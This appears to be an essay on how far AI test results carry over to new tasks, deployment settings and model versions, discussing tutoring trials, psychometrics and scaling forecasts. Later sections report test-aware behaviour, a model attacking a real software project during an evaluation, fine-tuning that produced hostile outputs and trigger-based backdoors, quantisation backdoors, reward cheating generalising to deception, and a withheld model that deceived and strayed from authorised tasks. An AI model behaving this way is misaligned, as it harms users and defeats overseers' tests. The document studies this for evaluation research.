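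The November evaluation included tasks that separate the two claims. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many human designs the same staff would have accepted, but the second includes a human comparison. Both tasks, like the coding tasks, resemble parts of AI research, so strong results on one part of that research were a poor guide to results on the others.

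Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader comparison with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he derives from METR's work are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios do not directly measure an error by METR, because Naam extrapolated his horizons from a separate index of model capability. The companies' work also differs from METR's tasks in more than one way, so we cannot tell from the ratios how much of the gap comes from the type of task. But a gap this large is a good reason not to read "week-long tasks" as "a week of any employee's work".

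### Abilities as places in a network

A tester who finds that results on checkable and uncheckable tasks diverge might conclude that the tasks require different abilities. We then need an account of when two tasks require the same ability. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a network of relations linking the ability to particular tasks and to other abilities. The idea comes from a 1955 article by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

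Freiesleben proposes that researchers describe the network before they build a benchmark, starting from an established theory of human abilities. On such a theory, reasoning includes continuing sequences, solving logical puzzles and planning. It should correlate with working memory but very little with emotional intelligence. Researchers then build a test for each task and check that independent tests of the same task agree. Finally, they combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations across many models match the theory's predictions.

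The network suits Goodman's condition that we should explain dispositions through actual occurrences, because researchers can check every relation in it against test results. Freiesleben rejects the requirement that reasoning exist as a cause inside the model, because researchers have so far found such causes mainly for narrow behaviour like addition. The network also rules out rival explanations that a single test cannot. For example, a model that exploits a flaw in one sequence test will probably not do equally well on a different sequence test or on planning.

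The check that *unrelated* abilities have uncorrelated scores is harder to pass. If one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a model's reasoning score will probably correlate with its emotional intelligence score too, contrary to the human theory. We might then blame the tests, or conclude that abilities have a different structure in language models. Freiesleben admits there is no straightforward way to decide, and recommends suspecting the benchmarks first because their makers seldom validate them well. That is reasonable advice for now, but if researchers always blamed the tests, no result could count against the network.

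### Coverage and reach

Freiesleben notes that networks are easier to build for language models than for people, because a researcher can give the same model any number of tests. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that even a well-supported network does not show that its relations still hold when the task or system changes. Adding domains to a battery increases its *coverage*, the range of task types on which we have results. A claim about an untested type depends on *reach*, which is how well results on some types predict results on others.

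Suppose two models each take tests in ten domains and average 80 per cent. The first scores 82 in five domains and 78 in the rest, while the second scores 100 in five and 60 in the rest. Both have the same coverage. To measure reach, we can hide each domain in turn and predict its score from the average of the other nine. The predictions miss by about 2 points for the first model and about 22 for the second. For an eleventh domain, "about 80" is a fair prediction for the first model but a poor one for the second.

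In Goodman's terms, the hidden domains test an overhypothesis about how uniform a model's scores are across domains. With a better predictor, we might still be able to predict the second model's score on a new domain. If its five high scores all came from domains where a program can check the answer, then knowing whether a program can check answers in the eleventh domain would help us predict the model's score there. We would first have to test this predictor on further domains.

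How far test results can be projected also depends on how much the withheld tasks differ from the rest. The ADeLe predictions were less accurate for withheld benchmarks than for withheld tasks, probably because the remaining benchmarks often contained tasks similar to a withheld one. A tester who withholds one branch of algebra and predicts performance on it from the others learns about performance on algebra. To support a claim about legal memos, the tester would have to withhold tasks that differ from the rest as much as legal memos do, and predict the results before seeing them.

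## Projecting to new settings

A tester who accurately predicts a model's results on suitable held-out tasks has still learned only how the model does those tasks under test conditions. The algebra tester gave the model each problem in full, with a fixed prompt and output limit, and graded the final answer. Suppose a school wants the model to help pupils with the same problems. Pupils will leave out numbers or paste in half a question, the school's software will add its own instructions, and a teacher may or may not be watching. The stakes also change, because a pupil who trusts a wrong answer may repeat the mistake in an exam.

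Some settings mask an ability. If the school tells the model to give hints and never answers, the model will stop solving problems for pupils, although it still can. The head teacher should test the model with that instruction in place, since that is how pupils will use it. A setting can also leave an ability unused. If no pupil asks for help, the school learns little about how well the model explains algebra, just as the workshop learns little about a strip that nobody presses.

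### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the best result, from a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. On tests written and run by an outside firm, the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

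*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, they spent these sessions on the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available on the page. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those in other year groups. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would have led us to expect about the same gain.

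In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 30 instructors and 2,379 students at a large US university. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

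| Trial | How students met the tutor | How much they used it | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons planned around it | 69% had at least 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | One click away during practice | Median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| US university | On the course website, if they chose to open it | About 15% used it at least once | −0.37 |

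"AI tutoring improves learning" is therefore a poor hypothesis to project, because "AI tutoring" covers settings with little in common. The table suggests that the amount of use matters, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the subject, the tutor and the test.

We can't settle the question by comparing students who use a tutor a lot with those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Liu, in which 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to an AI tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but that may be because they were keener on mathematics.

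The university result is hard to interpret. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) objects that so little use could hardly have had so large an effect. If the assistant affected only the 15 per cent of students who opened it, they must have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15), which is not believable. Either the assistant changed the courses in some other way, or the two groups of instructors differed by chance. Chance differences matter because there were only 30 instructors. If results for students of the same instructor had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,379 students would provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones.

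The trial is thus weak evidence that the assistant harms learning, though it gives no reason to expect gains from access alone. It also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant answered directly by default and only two instructors had its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer, switched on at the end of term. Of the students' requests, 74 per cent were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11 per cent were for practice or help preparing for tests.

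Two other studies count against the simplest explanations of the loss, which are that AI does not help university students learn and that current models teach badly. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. Most of the scores came from supervised exams on paper. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors. However, the students in that study had come for tutoring, so a school whose pupils rarely ask for help would be unwise to expect the same gains.

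### Reweighting results for a new population

Sometimes we know how a new setting differs and can adjust for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may carry the result of an experiment over to a population in which nobody has run one. They call this problem *transportability*. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If z is an age group, the adjustment is:

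P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all values of z

The asterisk marks New York, and "do(x)" means that somebody assigns the treatment x instead of observing who takes it. The formula weights the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

We can do the same with the trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils who began with stronger mathematics gained more. For each standard deviation by which a pupil's first test score was higher, the benefit was 0.195 larger. If the first scores followed a normal curve, this implies an average gain of about 0.41 for the stronger half of pupils and 0.10 for the weaker half. Suppose a new school takes only 20 per cent of its pupils from the range of the stronger half and 80 per cent from that of the weaker half:

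0.20 × 0.41 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.16

We should then expect a gain of about 0.16 at the new school instead of 0.26. This assumes that pupils with the same starting level benefit equally in both places, and we can't tell from the Sierra Leone results whether they do. Teachers at the new school may have had no training with Gemini, for instance, or their pupils may read less well.

Pearl and Bareinboim show how easily the assumption fails when we adjust for the wrong feature. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles recorded language skill instead of age, and language skill matters only as a sign of age. The Los Angeles result needs no adjustment if New Yorkers differ in language skill because they learn languages earlier and the two cities have the same ages, but it does if New Yorkers differ because they are older. The data on language skill could be identical in both cases. In Goodman's terms,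 the same records fit rival projections, so we need to know why the populations differ before we can choose a formula.

It would be easy to make this mistake with the tutor trials, because two of their results match. From the Sierra Leone figures, we would expect pupils one standard deviation below average to gain 0.258 − 0.195, or about 0.06, and pupils in Tennessee who were behind in mathematics did gain about 0.06. But the match may well be a coincidence, because a pupil's position relative to classmates is only a rough sign of what the pupil knows. A Tennessee pupil who is behind may know more mathematics than the average pupil in the Sierra Leone trial.

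Hours of use present another problem, because they are partly a result of giving students the tutor. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that for such a feature we need to know its distribution in the new population *once people have the treatment*. A school that has never had an AI tutor cannot look this up. In Sierra Leone, each extra hour was associated with a gain of about 0.016 standard deviations, so pupils who used Gemini for three hours might gain about 0.05, and those who used it for fifteen might gain 0.24. The school would have to lend the tutor to some classes to find out which figure is closer.

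Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers readily list what might go wrong when they generalise but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so. Their method requires researchers to state whether each cause of the outcome may differ in the new setting. If they have no reason to think that any of the causes is the same in both settings, the method does not justify generalising.

### From tests to work

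AI models can do well on coding tests and still slow developers down in some settings. In METR's 2025 trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

That result concerns tools from the first half of 2025, and nobody should project it to current ones. METR tried to update it with a larger trial that began in August 2025. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably expected to gain most from it, so the trial is likely to underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150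 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. The participants were no longer a good guide to developers in general. METR also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, each using a model that METR chose at random. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two models on a single task, it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether the ratio would hold in the developers' usual work.

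Faster coding may also not lead to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents increased the amount of code people produced, but reviewers took longer, made more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for changes. Finished work did not increase as much as the amount of code. Anyone projecting from a coding test to a firm's output has to allow for how much code the firm's reviewers can handle, which coding tests don't measure.

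In medicine, the greatest difficulty may be the conversation between the user and the model. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave language models written descriptions of ten medical situations. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. The researchers then asked about 1,300 members of the public to imagine being in these situations, and randomly assigned some of them to use the same models. Those given a model named a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, and did no better than people who used their usual sources. The models' medical knowledge helped little when people left out symptoms or did not recognise the right suggestion. The models are now old and the participants were not ill, so neither percentage is a good estimate for today's patients. But the gap is evidence against projecting from "the model diagnoses the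 written case" to "a patient with the model finds out what is wrong".

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Psychologists often use people's questionnaire answers as an auxiliary predicate for their behaviour in other settings. People who agree with hostile statements about women, for example, tend to rate female job applicants lower. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the answers predict what models do.

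The researchers gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and paired each questionnaire with a task people might really ask of a model. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race. For morality, the models advised on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague. The researchers then ranked the models by questionnaire score and by behaviour.

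For every subject, the correlation between the two rankings was negative or only weakly positive. Some of the models with the lowest sexism or racism scores on the questionnaires showed the most bias in the tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity.

The questionnaires did well on another check, since models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47. A researcher who looked only at how the questionnaires' scores correlated might therefore have decided that the questionnaires worked. Freiesleben's networks of tests can rule out this error only if they include some links to how models behave in use.

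Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or race triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The answer format may matter too, since many models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Poor measures of behaviour alone probably don't explain the failure in all three subjects, though counting words is arguably a crude measure of sexism and each subject had only one matching task.

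Another possibility is that the questionnaires failed because psychologists had written them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with questions about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour was only 0.09, though it was 0.40 for how wordy the models were. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports match behaviour only selectively, and that earlier studies had put the questions and the tasks in separate sessions. A tester who relies on a model's answers about itself should therefore check them against the specific behaviour being tested.

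### When a model recognises a test

The most troublesome difference between two settings may be that a model takes one of them for a test. Write T(x) for "the model takes situation x for a test", and suppose T has been true of every situation in which testers have examined a model. If the model behaved well each time, the results fit both of these hypotheses:

- The model behaves well in every situation.
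- The model behaves well in situations it takes for tests, and badly in others.

Goodman's solution to the choice between "green" and "grue" does not help with this similar choice. Nobody had projected "grue", but people have often predicted that someone will behave differently when watched, as drivers do near speed cameras. Neither hypothesis is much better entrenched than the other, so we can't dismiss the unwelcome one as artificial.

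On the other hand, this rival is easier to test than "grue". Whether an emerald is grue depends on whether somebody examines it before t, so no examination before t can separate the two hypotheses. Here the behaviour depends on whether the situation *seems* to the model to be a test, so testers can examine situations that do not seem like tests.

The UK AI Security Institute reported results of this kind in October 2026. During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, though the Institute found that no harm resulted. One explanation was that the model thought the target was part of an exercise. When the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often. This counts against the explanation, unless the model did not believe what it was told. When the researchers asked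 the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated view was again a poor guide to its behaviour.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario but mentioned more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate could mean that they behave better, or that they recognise the test. Comparing runs of the same model is one way to investigate. Suppose a model attacks in 5 of 100 runs and mentions testing in 60 of them. If three attacks occur in those 60 runs and two in the other 40, recognition seems to make no difference. If all five occur in the other 40, the attack rate is 12.5 per cent when the model does not mention testing and zero when it does. Chance alone would produce that pattern less than 1 per cent of the time.

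This comparison has two weaknesses. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 40 runs may include some in which T was true. The runs may also differ in other ways, since a more realistic scenario may offer a stronger temptation as well as fewer signs of a test. Testers can reduce the second problem by changing only the signs of a test in the scenario.

The attack rate is also specific to the test setting. The Institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. The public service keeps those safeguards on, so the test rate is not an estimate of how often the model would attack anything when used through that service.

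### Getting evidence from the new setting

A trial in the setting where people will use the model supports a projection most directly. The university in Liu's study planned to offer its assistant to all 40,000 students, and its provost asked for a trial first. The university therefore didn't need to project from another university, but it still had to project to other instructors and later terms, because the trial covered one term and its 30 instructors were not a random sample of everyone who teaches there. Realistic trials are also slow. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default, and it later redesigned the tutor again because so few pupils asked it for help.

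When we suspect that one condition matters, it is quicker to vary only that condition. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, the textbook with an AI tutor available throughout, or the textbook with the same tutor available only after some independent reading. The gain came mainly from having the tutor throughout. Because the tutor and the material were the same, we can attribute the difference to the timing of access, which we could not do by comparing Sierra Leone with Tennessee. But this method tests only the conditions somebody thought to vary. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* lists three other common sources of support for a projection: direct samples from the new setting, background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeated studies at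 new sites or in new periods. Asserting that the old and new settings are similar is not a substitute for such evidence.

Developers can also make a prediction before release and check it afterwards. One method is to take conversations that people had with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the faults. People had these conversations for their own purposes, so they contain few signs that the model is being tested. The method works less well when a model acts over many steps, because the websites and files in the original task may have changed and the user can't respond to what the new model does.

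Suppose a developer uses this method to predict that 1 reply in 10,000 will contain a certain fault. After release, the developer checks 100,000 replies and finds 25 faults instead of the predicted 10, which is far too many to be due to chance. The developer can then check whether the new users make more of the requests that tend to produce the fault, and reweight the original prediction as in the example of Los Angeles and New York. If the reweighted prediction is still too low, the model behaves differently in use even on the same kinds of request, and the developer should not trust the next prediction without finding out why.

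Rare faults are difficult to predict in this way. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 replies, a test with 10,000 replies has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Monitoring after release covers many more cases, but it detects a fault only after a user has encountered it, and only if the developer knows what to look for. Asking users is not enough, because they can be wrong about their own experience. The developers in METR's study mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time.

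## Projecting to new model versions

If a developer replaces the model behind a school's AI tutor mid-term, the results from the first few weeks come from a build that pupils can no longer use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out that a developer tests "the model" and a customer uses "the model", and that people infer from the shared label that the two are the same. How much one can infer about a new build from an old result depends on what the developer changed.

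| Change | What usually stays the same | Main risk in relying on old results |
|---|---|---|
| Silent update under one name | Most of the training | Some answers change without notice |
| Fine-tuning or compression | The model underneath | Behaviour changes in areas nobody retests |
| Successor trained on the same lines | Methods and much of the data | The average improves but some results get worse |
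| Much larger model | The general design | Abilities appear that no earlier model had |

### One name, several builds

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index lists some builds separately, so we can see how much builds with the same name differ.

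| Name | Builds | Index scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May, August and November 2024 | 128.8, 129.1, 129.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March, May and June 2025 | 144.6, 143.0, 145.8 |
| GPT-4 | March and June 2023 | 126.2, 121.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Main and "Instant" models, 2026 | 158.7, 143.6 |

For GPT-4o, a result from May was a good guide to the average in November. The two GPT-4 scores have overlapping margins of error, even though GPT-4's usual answer to prime-number questions reversed between those two builds. An index of general capability is too coarse to detect such a change. The two GPT-5.5 models are 15 points apart, so a buyer who knows only that a product uses "GPT-5.5" knows very little about how capable the model is.

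A tester who still has the old build can compare it with the new one item by item. Suppose the old build solves 160 of 200 algebra problems and the new one solves 152. If we treat these as results from separate samples, the difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. Now suppose the new build failed 12 problems the old one had solved, and solved 4 the old one had failed. The other 184 results match, and using these paired results reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

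Some of those 16 changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the tester should run the old build twice. If those two runs disagree on 15 problems, 16 changes between the old build and the new one are unremarkable. The tester has to do this before the developer withdraws the old build, so it is worth keeping complete answers as well as scores.

Conversely, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A result on ordinary programming probably carries over from one to the other, but a result on how often Fable refuses to help with a cyberattack does not, because the products differ in their safeguards.

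### Small changes with wide effects

Fine-tuning is brief, but it can change more than the developer meant to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on the same questions.

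Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. Models fine-tuned on the same flawed code did not change either if the user in the examples had asked for it to teach a security class. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself. A tester who judged the risk by the subject of the training data would have retested only the model's programming and missed the change in what it said about people.

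Betley and colleagues also trained a version on code that was flawed only when the user's message contained a certain marker. This version gave hostile answers almost only when the marker was present. Tests without the marker would have supported the false conclusion that fine-tuning had left the model's general behaviour unchanged. Similarly, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in situations outside that training.

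Such changes may have a usable internal sign. Researchers at OpenAI compared activations before and after fine-tuning, and reported in 2025 that one pattern, which they associated with a "toxic persona", helped predict which models would behave badly. The presence of this pattern is an auxiliary predicate of models, and a tester can check for it without guessing which question will bring out the behaviour. But it has been useful only for the kinds of fine-tuning that researchers have examined.

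*Quantisation*, a common form of compression, stores a model's numbers at lower precision to reduce the cost of running it. In 2024 Abhinav Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models often answered many questions differently from the originals but matched them in accuracy, because the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. The same year, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit quantisation by building models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once a user compressed them. In ordinary cases, a compressed model's average accuracy is probably close to the original's, but anyone who needs a particular answer to stay the same has to test the compressed model.

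### What makes a family more than a label

Results from one sample of bismuth hold for other samples, but whether results from one GPT-5 model hold for the rest of the family depends on what the models share. Models that start from the same pretrained weights have probably memorised the same test items, so a leak that inflated one model's score will inflate the others. Their agreement is then weak evidence of ability. Models that share only a training method may have similar average scores but different weaknesses, as the fifty image classifiers studied by D'Amour and colleagues did.

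We can test whether a model's family name helps predict its results by hiding those results and predicting them twice, once from its relatives and once from unrelated models with similar general scores. If the relatives give no better predictions, the name adds no predictive information beyond the general score. To support a claim about untested families, we have to hide the results of whole families. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* similarly recommends repeating a study on a new "system lineage" when the claim extends to new lineages.

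The index includes a model family whose past scores predicted new ones for a while. Leaving out the specialised Codex and Pro models, OpenAI's scores rose from 149.6 for GPT-5.1 to 153.3 for GPT-5.2, 156.5 for GPT-5.4 and 158.7 for GPT-5.5. The average step was 3.0 points, which predicts 161.7 for the next version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1. Another step of that size would have given about 164, but GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The margins of error are around 3 points each way, so the first prediction was partly lucky. Even so, the rule that worked within the GPT-5 generation badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra.

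### Forecasting from smaller models

Before training a very large model, developers train small ones and extend the pattern. They often assume that error falls as a power of the computing power, C, spent on training:

E = aC^(−b)

Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.40, and one with ten times the computing power has an error rate of 0.32. If every tenfold increase multiplies the error rate by 0.8, the next will bring it to 0.256. But the same two results also fit a curve that levels off at 0.20, where each tenfold increase multiplies the distance from 0.20 by 0.6. On this curve, the next error rate is 0.272. The two predictions are close at first, but for a model with a thousand times the computing power of the second, they are 0.16 and 0.23.

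OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Forecasts for particular tasks were less dependable. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet was wise after being told a misleading outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well, so a tester who extended the downward trend would have predicted its result wrongly.

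Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 models that other people had already released. The difficulty is that different families get different results from the same computing power. The proposed solution has two steps, which we can write for a model m in family f, simplified to a single measure of capability:

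S = θ log₁₀ C + ν

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

S summarises the model's scores on standard benchmarks, much as a general factor does. θ and ν are specific to the model's family and describe how efficiently that family turns computing power into capability. β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. Suppose S rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in computing power, and β is 2 and α is −5 for some task. Models with S at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will then succeed 5, 27, 73 and 95 per cent of the time. Someone who had tested only the first and third models might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the curve is smooth.

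Ruan reported that several abilities that had seemed to emerge abruptly followed curves of this shape and were predictable from small models. GPT-4's performance as an agent was also predictable from simpler, non-agentic tests. These results support the second step, from S to the task. That step requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it cannot forecast a model that nobody has built. Such a forecast also requires the first step, and a new family has no record from which to estimate θ and ν.

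Reasoning models were a hard test of the first step, because they improved greatly without a matching increase in pretraining. We could reasonably treat them as a new family with its own values if we decided to do so before seeing the results. But if we may declare a new family whenever a forecast fails, no result can count against the method, just as no rod can count as inflexible if we call every press that fails to bend it unsuitable.

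### A trend that broke

Forecasters can also ignore computing power and extend the trend in the best scores over time. Epoch AI fairly calls such an extension of its index a "naive forecast". The best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. On that trend, the expected score in mid-December 2024 was about 134, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 129 to 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out that week and scored 142.7, above that interval.

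The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but it is less clear when the change began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used an earlier set of results and put the acceleration in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Analysts can therefore agree that a trend has changed but disagree about when the new one started, and so about its slope.

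Epoch AI had fitted the newer trend to leading models released up to June, and it implied a score of 168 for the second week of November 2026, with an interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. The forecast was 6 points too low, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

A score at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of a new trend, since about one model in twenty should land above the interval even if nothing has changed. But GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. The results so far fit both a lasting acceleration and a single jump, so a planner should prepare for either. The forecasts from these two hypotheses differ more each month.

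Even a correct forecast of the index would not establish what the model could do in a job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Successors that did worse

Results from a test called TASTE give some reason to doubt that a new model can do whatever its predecessors could, even when average performance is rising. Baig, Joren and Benton published the test in August 2026. A model picks the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the testers compare its choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance,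 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

The 60 per cent score may have been partly luck, so the evidence does not establish that models lost an ability. Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55, and someone who guessed every time would get at least that many right about 4 per cent of the time. If ten models all guessed, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of them would reach 55, so picking out the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. Whether the models lost an ability or the score was partly luck, the large gains in general capability did not bring the expected gain in judging research.

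Better general scores do not guarantee better conduct either. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Anyone who had projected GPT-6 Astra's acceptable results to its successor would have been wrong. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new build, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

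### Perplexity as a sign of what is coming

Testing a finished model cannot warn developers before they build it. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed an earlier sign. During *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If p₁ is the probability that it gives to the first token that actually comes next in some unseen text, p₂ to the second, and so on up to N, then:

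log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower log-perplexity is better. At 0.90, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, and at 0.70, among 2. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting tokens. He expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

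This proposal uses an auxiliary predicate, "has a log-perplexity below 0.70", which a developer can observe early and which is meant to mark models that may have untested abilities. Its great attraction is that testers do not need to know in advance which abilities to look for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss (the same quantity) can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that it takes no account of *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

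| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds two of Anthropic's worries about how developers would respond. They would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. The past relation between loss and ability was also observed when nobody had a reason to keep the loss above a limit, and it might not hold once developers had such a reason.

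Comparing different companies' models is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms sum to −900 for both. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to use the same text, and OpenAI took its test text from its own private code.

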